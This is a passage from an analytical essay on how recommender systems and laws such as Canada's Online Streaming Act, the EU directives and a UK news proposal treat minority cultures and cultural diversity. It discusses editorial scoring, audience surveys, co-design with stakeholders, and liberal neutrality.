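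Phillips still wants a form of multiculturalism, and abolishing cultural categories would not achieve it. Without a label for Kurdish music, nobody could show that a service was making it hard to find. Her argument is strongest against assigning listeners a culture and using it to decide what they should hear. It is weaker against labels that help people find songs, especially if a song can have several labels and its singer can contest them.

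Ferraro and colleagues also object that fairness metrics usually rely on fixed definitions of genres and identities that nobody has checked with the communities concerned. They propose that human editors define the categories by drawing on what they call a "value community". Its members share an interest or a taste, often in a particular genre, and know about it in varying degrees. They broadly agree about what is valuable and how it relates to social identities, though the agreement keeps shifting and some members always dissent. The editor's authority comes from her relationship with the community, whose judgement she passes on.

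### Testing the value community

This proposal bases membership in a cultural group on taste and knowledge instead of descent, so a German musicologist who has studied Kurdish song for 30 years can belong, and a Kurd who listens only to heavy metal doesn't have to. This answers essentialism well, since nobody has to prove an ethnicity or enjoy the music supposedly expected of them.

It also means that the people with the most at stake may have no say. The most dedicated experts on Kurdish music might be collectors who love village recordings from the 1960s and despise the electronic keyboards at Kurdish weddings. If the editor follows their advice, the service will represent Kurdish culture with music that many Kurds rarely play. The metal fan has no interest in the genre, but how the service portrays Kurds affects how her neighbours see her. A value community is therefore well qualified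 to judge music but much less qualified to speak for a people.

Disputes within a community are a harder test. Yazidis are a religious minority, most of whom speak Kurmanji. Some consider themselves Kurds, while others regard Yazidis as a separate people. Ferraro and colleagues expect such disagreements, but do not explain who chooses the editor, who can remove her or what happens when half of the community rejects her decision. Without such rules, it is unclear how she is accountable to anyone.

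How much this matters depends on how the label is used. If it only helps people to search, a Yazidi hymn can appear under both "Yazidi" and "Kurdish", and listeners can ignore the label they reject. If each label comes with reserved places in a playlist, counting the hymn as Kurdish may take a place that a Kurdish singer wanted, so somebody has to decide whether it counts. Services could therefore apply search labels freely and use formal procedures only for quotas. Editors could serve fixed terms and publish their reasons along with any objections, and their decisions could be appealed to a panel that includes both experts and ordinary listeners chosen by lot. Phillips ends her book by calling for more consultation with minorities. That would need much the same safeguards, because Cantle complained that older men spoke for whole communities in consultations.

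People with several identities can be left out even when every group has a good editor. Ferraro and colleagues' categories include female artists and artists from the Middle East. A playlist with one song by a Swedish woman and one by an Iraqi man covers both categories, and a service could make such playlists for years without playing a woman from the Middle East. When their procedure for mixing in promoted items picks a film by a South Asian woman for the category of female directors, it also counts the film toward the South Asia category and skips that category for the rest of the round. This is efficient, but the film takes a place that another South Asian director might have had.

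Checking every combination is impractical because ten categories make 45 pairs, and some pairs will contain hardly any songs. Editors could instead look for combinations that are repeatedly absent from their promoted lists, and ask people who belong to them whether the absence matters.

Nobody has yet tested how much real editors would change the results. Ferraro and colleagues stood in for the editors but were limited to the labels in their data, and only about a tenth of the items in the music test belonged to any category. They imitated different editorial policies by removing items from large categories at random, whereas the collectors in the Kurdish example would specifically leave out the keyboards.

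### How Swedish Radio's journalists score the news

Public broadcasters have gone further than most organisations in turning such judgements into numbers. At Swedish Radio, journalists assign the scores, as its head of digital news development explains in *This Swedish Radio algorithm gets reporters out in society* (Zachrison, 2020). Before a news clip appears, an editor rates its importance on a four-step scale from "light" to "extraordinary" and gives it a short, standard or long life span. The editor also rates how well it serves the broadcaster's public service values, such as reporting from the scene, covering neglected areas and communities, and including the voices of people affected.

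The software turns the ratings into a score that falls from the moment the clip is published. A significant story might start with 25 points and lead the playlist, but within a couple of hours a new story with average ratings will overtake it. A report from a neglected community therefore stays prominent for a few hours at most, unless the editor gives it a long life span.

Swedish Radio's values do not name any ethnic group, so the broadcaster needs no official list of groups and no data on its listeners' origins. Local newsrooms rate the items, partly to avoid a bias towards the big cities. But whether a community counts as neglected depends on what the local editor has noticed. Editors were also reluctant to use the whole scale. According to Zachrison, they rated most items "standard", which gave the software little information to distinguish between them.

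The technology vendor Autentika reports that stories with these public service values get 28 per cent more engagement. This does not show that the values attract listeners, because one of them is "compelling" storytelling, and well-made stories would probably get more engagement anyway.

The labels changed the journalism as well as the order in which it was presented. An ethnographic study, *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026), followed the broadcaster from 2018 to 2023. Reporters spent less time at their desks and worked harder to capture sounds that conveyed a place and their presence in it. The study concludes that the classifications changed the organisation more than the automatic sorting did. They also gave managers continuous data for auditing the work. *Managing Public Service*, which draws on observations and interviews with managers, likewise found that the project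 served to generate data about the newsroom's own activities.

Getting reporters out of the office may well help minorities, who have often been covered from a distance. But a reporter could raise a story's rating by adding street sounds from an immigrant suburb and still let a politician from elsewhere explain the suburb's problems.

### Asking the audience

NPO instead asks viewers, and it reported an average public value score of 8.2 for its television programmes in 2023. These scores matter more as editors hand daily choices over to automated systems. By 2024, NPO's homepage was fully automated and traded off engagement against discovery, according to *Personalization as a public service*, from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU).

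NPO asks people about programmes they have watched, so a series for a small community gets its score mainly from the people it was made for. But people who like a programme are more likely to have watched it, and the score cannot measure whether anyone else would have found it valuable.

In Australia, James Meese and Kyle Herbertson propose asking a representative sample of the whole population to rate news articles. Their 2025 paper, *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders*, describes the method but does not yet report survey results. They collect every article a popular news site publishes in a month. Software measures each headline's emotional tone, unusual word combinations and resemblance to clickbait, and uses Wikipedia page views to estimate how well known the people and places in it are. The software then groups similar articles and draws a sample from every group. Survey participants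 rate some of the sampled articles by how much each one interests them and how valuable it is to the public. A model learns which features go with high ratings and predicts scores for articles nobody has rated.

Meese and Herbertson want the method to protect minority views from being overridden, but a representative sample makes that difficult. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people make up just under 4 per cent of Australia's population. If 25 people rate each article, on average only one will be Indigenous. Suppose she gives a report on an Aboriginal language programme 10 out of 10 and the other 24 give it 5. The report averages 5.2 and ranks below a story about interest rates that everyone rates 7. The survey would have to recruit extra Indigenous participants and report their ratings separately, which again requires ethnic data.

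The prediction step could lose still more. Software that measures fame, tone and surprise would score "Language centre opens in Alice Springs" and "Shopping centre opens in Alice Springs" much the same, so the model might give them similar public value.

A language model that reads whole articles could tell these two apart. Yepnews describes a "Public Service Algorithm" that several European public newsrooms developed. It uses a language model to help editors find articles with qualities such as in-depth analysis or seldom-heard voices. But whose voices are seldom heard depends on the country. Hungarian speakers are a minority in Romania and the majority in Hungary, so the model needs to account for which country's news it is assessing.

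Broadcasters should also check their measures on real audiences. On ARD Mediathek, a German public video service, Hauck, Huber and colleagues (2025) found that tests on past data favoured a modern neural network, but in a live trial a much simpler method that recommends similar items did best on both engagement and public value.

### Designing the measures with stakeholders

Co-design involves the people affected before anyone chooses the metrics. *A Multistakeholder Approach to Value-Driven Co-Design of Recommender System Evaluation Metrics* (Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Vogeler and Kowald, 2025) describes this process at Monasterium.net, an online archive of more than 685,000 medieval documents. The researchers chose 25 experts from over 70 candidates and divided them into five groups, which included archivists, software developers, researchers and publishers. Each group spent an hour discussing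 realistic situations and deliberately provocative statements. The researchers then coded the transcripts for the values participants expressed.

All the groups wanted relevant recommendations, and ranking documents by popularity met strong opposition. One participant pointed out that a document nobody has looked at for 150 years might be especially worth studying. Participants disagreed about whether to represent all collections equally or give more prominence to outstanding items. Several warned that the catalogue itself was biased, and one thought its gaps perpetuate the interests of nineteenth- and early twentieth-century scholars.

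Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues turned these concerns into eight proposed measures. One compares how often the system recommends each collection, period and type of document. Another adjusts relevance scores to account for incomplete descriptions, so that well-documented collections do not automatically rank higher. A music service could make a similar adjustment for poorly labelled traditions. Nobody has tested the measures yet, and the researchers acknowledge that their groups under-represented non-experts.

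The discussions also did not settle the disagreement about equal representation. Another measure would combine the different groups' satisfaction using weights, but somebody would have to choose the weights. Living musicians, unlike medieval scribes, can object to how an archive describes them, so co-design for a minority's music would need more people from outside the professions and a procedure for handling objections after the workshops end.

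Decisions made in a workshop can be lost when the system is built. In *Democratic Algorithms*, Poechhacker (2024) used ethnographic fieldwork to follow a public broadcaster as it built a recommender. He treats the recommender as a political and organisational product as well as a technical one, and asks whether such a system is compatible with a democratic constitution. *Balancing Needs and Values* reports on workshops and interviews with journalists, editors and technical staff who were developing value-driven recommendations at a leading Dutch news platform, where technical considerations tended to take priority. The same could easily happen with cultural categories. If a community asks for a distinction between Yazidi and other Kurmanji songs but the database contains only countries, the engineers will be tempted to use countries.

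## Whether a democratic state may require cultural goals

Engineers can drop the categories a community asked for partly because no law requires them to keep those categories. Canada, Quebec and the European Union now have laws on what platforms show people, and the British government has proposed one for news. Such a law is harder to justify than a broadcaster's own decision to adopt the same goals, because companies cannot opt out and a listener who dislikes the result cannot switch to a service that ignores the law.

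### The argument for a neutral state

Liberal neutrality is the view that a state should not rank its citizens' ways of life. In his essay *Liberalism* (1978), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a government treats people as equals only if its decisions do not depend on any particular view of what makes a life good. Citizens disagree about the worth of opera, prayer and video games. If a government requires every feed to include Sámi songs because it thinks them finer than pop, it treats the pop fan's judgement about her own life as inferior.

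In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that the state could not subsidise opera or theatre on the ground that they are intrinsically valuable, though citizens could agree to fund them together if practically everyone who paid did so willingly.

There is also a practical argument against letting the state promote culture. Majorities win elections, so a state with that power will probably promote the majority's culture. Minorities who want the state to have that power may therefore regret it.

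Neutrality can apply to a law's effects or to its justification. Neutral effects are impossible, since even copyright law helps some musical traditions more than others, so most defenders of neutrality ask only for neutral reasons. This restricts a government's reasons more than its policies. Suppose two governments each require music services to give Sámi songs one place in 20, one on the grounds that Sámi music is superior and the other on the grounds that Sámi listeners have to search harder than other people for their own music. Only the first government violates neutrality, because its justification ranks ways of life.

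### Why a state might act anyway

Critics of neutrality point out that no ranking is neutral and that popularity bias usually favours the majority's culture, but this does not show that the state should choose the order instead. Governments have a duty to be neutral, while a private company may favour some works over others, just as a bookshop may. The critics' point is stronger when a few companies control most of what a country hears, because leaving the ranking to them is then also a political decision.

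A second argument treats shared culture as a public good, meaning one from which everyone benefits whether or not they contribute. Suppose a service has 1,000 listeners. Getting to know some of their neighbours' songs costs each of them 5 points of enjoyment, but each gains 0.01 points for every listener who gets to know them. If all of them do it, each gains 10 points and loses 5. A listener who does it alone loses 5 and gains 0.01, so nobody starts. In general, people fail to provide something they all want when

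$$nb > c > b$$

where $n$ is the number of people, $c$ is the cost to each person who contributes and $b$ is the benefit that one contribution brings to each person. A law could then make everyone better off by their own standards, without the government having an opinion about the songs.

People's differing standards create a difficulty for a rule that applies to everyone. If 300 of 1,000 listeners do not care what their neighbours know, the rule leaves 700 people better off by 5 points and 300 worse off by 5. The 300 are made worse off for the sake of other people's idea of a good society, which neutrality was meant to prevent. They can skip the songs to reduce their loss, but then they contribute less to the shared knowledge.

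Dworkin himself defended some public support for the arts. In *Can a Liberal State Support Art?* (1985), he argued that people inherit a culture that determines which kinds of life they can imagine, and that they should leave it at least as rich for their successors. He concluded that the state should protect the culture's range and inventiveness instead of picking excellent works. Kymlicka suggested doing this through tax credits, so that individuals would decide which parts of the culture got the money. Both proposals concern what people can choose from, without giving officials control over what a listener hears next.

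The argument from justice to minorities fits neutrality best. Kymlicka argues that members of a minority have worse access to their own culture through no choice of their own, and that the state may correct this disadvantage as it would any other. On this argument, state support should be proportionate to the disadvantage and end when it does, and a majority that can already find its own music easily has no claim to support.

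### Free speech and government control of ranking

A government that can order a platform to rank minority songs higher can also try to use that power to make its critics harder to find. Free speech lawyers therefore object to the power itself, even if it is first used for a good purpose. They also argue that selecting and arranging other people's work is a form of speech for a platform, as it is for a newspaper editor.

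American courts have gone furthest in this direction. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Texas and Florida laws on content moderation, the Supreme Court said that platforms express themselves when they apply their own standards in choosing which posts appear in a feed. Governments may not interfere with those choices just to achieve what they consider a better balance of views. The court left open whether the same protection covers an algorithm that responds only to users' behaviour. A company that says its feed simply gives people what they click on may therefore have a weaker claim that the feed is its own speech.

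The US Supreme Court has allowed some laws that require companies to carry other people's content. In 1997 it narrowly upheld a law requiring cable companies to carry local television stations, partly because the law did not select stations by their opinions. European law gives governments more room to intervene. In *Centro Europa 7 v. Italy* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights held that free expression can require states to secure effective pluralism in broadcasting, as well as to refrain from interfering with speech.

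The danger depends a good deal on what the law classifies. An official who decides whether a news source is trustworthy has much more opportunity to punish dissent than one who decides whether a song is in Welsh. A working group of policy experts recommends in the Forum on Information and Democracy's *Pluralism of News and Information in Curation and Indexing Algorithms* (2023) that rules requiring prominence for specific content be narrow. The group accepts priority for official information on matters such as elections, public health and suicide prevention. For everything else it prefers measures that spread control, such as letting users choose among competing recommenders and making the default non-personalised or random.

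### What existing laws govern

A law can regulate the catalogue, the prominence of some items within it, the ranking itself or the choices available to users. Media policy used to concentrate on the catalogue. Helberger, Moeller and Vrijenhoek explained in *Diversity by design* (2020), a paper for the Canadian government, that policymakers became interested in what people were exposed to when there was more content than anyone could consume.

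| Measure | What it governs | Test of compliance | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Online Streaming Act | Prominence and recommendations, but not the choice of algorithm | Commitments that the regulator will agree with each service | No specific discoverability rules yet |
| Quebec's discoverability law | Catalogue and prominence of French-language works | Depends on future regulations | No detailed rules yet |
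| EU Audiovisual Media Services Directive | Catalogue and prominence of European films and series | 30 per cent of titles; no common test for prominence | In force |
| EU Digital Services Act | Disclosure, user choice and assessment of risks | Published criteria, an option without profiling, audits | In force |
| British proposal | Prominence of news on social media | Undecided | Consultation closed in August |
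| UNESCO convention | States' freedom to adopt cultural policies | Reports by states every four years | In force since 2007 |

None of these measures prescribes a ranking formula, and most leave companies to decide how to achieve the required result.

### Canada and Quebec

Canada's Online Streaming Act of 2023 amended the country's broadcasting law to cover services such as Netflix and Spotify. Under the act, online services should clearly promote and recommend Canadian programmes in English, French and Indigenous languages. Although the regulator can demand this result, the act forbids it to require a specific algorithm or source code, according to a Canadian Press report carried by the radio station CJME.

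That regulator, the CRTC (2026), published its framework in May. Its definition of discoverability is close to the one the culture ministries of Quebec and France use. Under the framework, services should make a full range of Canadian and Indigenous content easy to find, present it prominently and measure the results. They should also include it in general playlists and categories instead of confining it to a Canadian section. A service could, for example, let users filter search results for works originally in French.

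The framework contains no numerical targets. The CRTC found no accepted way to measure visibility across platforms, and services do not agree on which songs and programmes are Canadian. The CRTC will therefore ask each service to record a baseline, propose commitments and report on them. The suggested measures include how often the service shows Canadian and Indigenous content, how often people click on it and how long they watch or listen. The policy's effect on what Canadians hear is not yet known, and the CRTC expects its first general review after three years of reporting. It can tighten the conditions if they do not work.

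Foreign streaming companies told the CRTC that they already promote Canadian work and generally opposed detailed rules. The American government has called the Act discriminatory. When trade talks between the two countries collapsed in August 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney said American demands on discoverability would have limited Canada's ability to protect its culture and the French language. The American trade representative replied that French had not been an issue and blamed the rules that make streaming companies pay towards Canadian productions.

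Those payments are a separate policy, and Ottawa has retreated on them. The CRTC had tripled the charge from 5 per cent of Canadian revenue, and in June the government told it to reconsider. In September the government still planned to eliminate the contributions, according to Legree's *Nothing further to report* (2026). By November the culture minister, Marc Miller, insisted that the companies would eventually have to pay, but he would not give a date, according to Van Dyk's *Culture minister insists Canada will eventually force streaming giants to pay* (2026). Meanwhile, the Government of Canada (2026) has promised 600 million Canadian dollars a year of public money for music, film and television.

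Public funding avoids the free speech objection to controlling feeds and resembles what Dworkin and Kymlicka would accept. But it mainly adds works to the catalogue. If a recommender never selects the new songs as candidates, the money will keep musicians employed without bringing them many listeners.

Quebec has gone further in principle by making access to original French-language cultural content, and the discoverability of that content, a right under its human rights charter. The law, introduced as Bill 109 in 2025, covers streaming services and the makers of connected televisions, and lets the government set quantities or proportions of French-language works by regulation. The government had not written those rules by August 2026. CJME reports that the law may face a court challenge because broadcasting is a federal responsibility in Canada.

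### Quotas and user choice in the European Union

The European Union's Audiovisual Media Services Directive, as revised in 2018, requires on-demand video services to reserve at least 30 per cent of their catalogues for European works and to make those works prominent. Services with small audiences or low turnover are exempt. Under European Commission guidelines, a film counts as one title, as does a season of a series. The directive suggests ways to achieve prominence, such as a section on the home page or a search filter, but sets no minimum share of recommendations or viewing.

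Because the quota counts titles, a service can meet it without changing what anyone watches. A catalogue of 3,000 titles needs 900 European ones, and a company can buy the rights to old films cheaply and put them where few people will scroll. Regulators can easily check the number of titles, but to find out whether the rule changed what people watched, they would need records of what the service showed and what people played, and the same records from a similar service that had no quota. The directive requires the Commission to deliver an evaluation by 19 December 2026.

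France has required many radio stations since the 1990s to devote a large share of their songs to French-language music, and some met the requirement by repeating a few hits. In 2016 the French parliament changed the rule so that, once a station's ten most-played French-language songs made up more than half of its French-language plays, further plays of those songs no longer counted toward the quota. A streaming service under a similar quota would have the same incentive to repeat hits, and popularity bias would make this the easiest way to comply.

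The directive covers video but not music. In 2024 the European Parliament called for measures to make European music more visible on streaming services, but its resolution is not binding.

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria their recommenders use. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests. These larger platforms must assess the risks their systems pose to, for example, media pluralism, civic debate and non-discrimination, take steps to reduce them, and pay for independent audits. The list of risks does not mention cultural diversity. Netflix mostly falls outside the Act because it licenses its catalogue instead of hosting what users upload.

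The option without profiling protects individual autonomy but need not help minorities. A music platform could comply by offering everyone the national top 50, which would suit a Sámi listener even less than her personalised feed. Few people change their settings, and companies can make it harder to do so. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled against Meta because Facebook and Instagram kept returning users to the profiled feed after they had chosen the other one. The Forum on Information and Democracy warned that platforms can respond to transparency laws by publishing regular reports without changing their practices.

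The EU's Digital Markets Act also limits how the largest platforms rank items, for example by forbidding them to favour their own products. Its purpose is fair competition, and a platform can treat all sellers fairly while still showing everyone the same majority culture. Franck and Peitz conclude that the Act does not regulate the power to recommend as such.

### The British proposal on news

British law already gives public service channels the first five places in television programme guides, and the Media Act 2024 extends prominence to their on-demand services on smart televisions. The UK government's *Watch this space* (2026), a consultation paper published in June, considers legislation that would require social media companies, and possibly video platforms, to make trustworthy news easy to find. The government's main example is the riots that followed a fatal stabbing in Southport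 in the summer of 2024. The communications regulator, Ofcom, found that recommendations had helped spread misleading and divisive claims.

YouTube has warned its creators that such a law could force it to promote large broadcasters' videos regardless of what audiences prefer, as Ubergizmo's *Proposed Law Could Radically Shift YouTube And TikTok Recommendations* (2026) reports. The warning describes only one possible form of the law. The government plans to test several methods before choosing one. It could, for example, require a labelled shelf of news on the home page, which would interfere much less with personalisation than a change to everybody's feed. For public service programmes other than news, the government still prefers voluntary agreements between broadcasters and platforms.

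The choice of sources is more troubling. The government has not decided what makes a news provider trustworthy, though it promises open criteria and checks to protect media freedom. It may begin with the definition of a recognised news publisher in the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires a standards code, a complaints procedure and material by more than one person. These requirements concern how a publisher works, so officials would not need to judge its opinions. But they favour established outlets. A journalist who runs a Somali-language news channel alone could not qualify, however accurate her reports, and her work might appear lower in the feed as larger publishers' work moved up.

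The evidence that the policy would work is weak. The consultation paper says that people who use public service news know more, trust institutions more and are less polarised, but they may have been better informed and more trusting before they chose that news. The consultation closed on 31 August, and techUK (2026), a trade association for technology companies, notes that ministers left many of the main decisions to a later document with no publication date.

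### The UNESCO convention

In 2005 UNESCO's members agreed a convention to protect and promote diverse cultural expressions. It affirms that states may support their own cultural industries and regulate to create opportunities for domestic works, including through rules on language, but requires them to respect human rights in doing so. The convention predates most large recommenders and sets no rules for them, although guidelines its parties approved in 2017 apply its principles to digital services.

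States mainly use UNESCO's 2005 convention on the diversity of cultural expressions to defend their cultural policies against the charge of disguised protectionism. This defence is weak in the cases that matter most, because the convention does not override obligations under other treaties, and the United States, home to most of the large platforms, never joined. Canada was the first country to ratify the convention but still faced a dispute over its Online Streaming Act. States report on their policies every four years, but they cannot be fined for doing little.

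The convention acknowledges that cultural diversity exists within countries as well as between them. It asks states to try to create conditions in which people can make and enjoy their own cultural expressions, with attention to minorities and Indigenous peoples. This request is much weaker than the convention's affirmation of what states may do for culture on their territory in general.

### When national rules miss minorities

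Many of these rules protect a country's culture from foreign competition. A minority may gain from that, gain nothing or lose. Let $D$ be the share of all plays that go to domestic songs and $m$ the minority's share of those domestic plays. The minority's share of all plays is then

$$E = D \times m$$

Suppose domestic songs have 10 per cent of all plays and a minority's musicians have 8 per cent of those domestic plays, or 0.8 per cent overall. A new law raises the domestic share to 30 per cent. If the service fills the quota with national stars and the minority's share of domestic plays falls to 2 per cent, the minority's overall share drops to 0.6 per cent, even though the regulator would report that the domestic share had tripled.

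Minorities who speak the main language of a neighbouring country can lose more from national content quotas. For example, a law requiring half of every playlist to come from Romanian artists could limit how much music from Hungary a Hungarian-speaking listener in Romania hears.

| Songs in her playlist of 20 | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| From Hungary | 12 | 6 |
| By Hungarian-speaking singers from Romania | 2 | 2 |
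| In Romanian, from Romania | 2 | 8 |
| In English, from abroad | 4 | 4 |

The playlist now meets the quota, with ten domestic songs instead of four. The listener has lost six of her 14 songs in Hungarian, and the local Hungarian-speaking singers have gained nothing. A quota for European works would have been better for her, because songs from Hungary would have counted towards it, but it would not have helped the local singers either.

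Some laws do name minorities. Spain's audiovisual law of 2022 reserves half of the European quota for works in Spain's official languages, and 40 per cent of that half for Catalan, Basque, Galician and the other regional ones. This comes to

$$0.30 \times 0.50 \times 0.40 = 0.06$$

or 6 per cent of a catalogue. However, EU law generally puts a video service under the rules of the country where it is established. Netflix has its European base in the Netherlands, so the 6 per cent does not bind it.

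Besides Canadian content, the CRTC expects services to make room for Indigenous languages, works that reflect the country's cultural diversity, and official-language minorities, which are French speakers outside Quebec and English speakers inside it. Yet English-speaking Quebeckers can hardly avoid music in their language, while a Punjabi singer in Ontario is covered only by the general wording on diversity. The suggested measures of clicks and listening time combine Canadian and Indigenous content. Unless services break those figures down by language and community, a few English-language stars could account for the whole improvement.

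In Quebec, the case for a French-language rule rests partly on justice for a minority, because French speakers are few in North America. But a quota for French-language songs does not help an Innu musician in the province who sings in Innu-aimun, and it may displace her songs. If a government defends the quota because French is vulnerable, it has a reason to do at least as much for languages that are even more vulnerable.

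Welsh, Britain's best-known minority language, received help without a new requirement. In January 2026 the BBC and the Welsh-language broadcaster S4C agreed to put S4C's programmes on the home page of the BBC's streaming service in Wales, and to promote its leading dramas and live sport across Britain. The agreement serves Welsh speakers and introduces other people to Welsh culture. But both partners are publicly funded public service broadcasters, and a commercial platform has less reason to make such an agreement. The principles for the British news proposal mention regional and local coverage and a plurality of views, but not linguistic or ethnic minorities.

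A law based on fair access could avoid ranking cultures or opinions. It would require large services to label the languages of songs and films, let people search by language, and report how easily speakers of each language find works they want. If speakers of a language had difficulty, the service would have to propose a remedy, and an independent regulator could require a minimum if the remedy failed. Users could still turn the promotion off. For groups that language does not identify, the regulator would need the consenting panels described earlier, because EU data law restricts the use of ethnic data.

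Regulators could also learn much more about the effects of such rules than they have from existing quotas by introducing them at different times on comparable services. The CRTC, for example, has to agree conditions with each service anyway, so it could stagger them and use the services still waiting to see what would have happened without the rule. It could then tell whether more people had listened to a minority's music or the service had only moved the songs to a more visible place.
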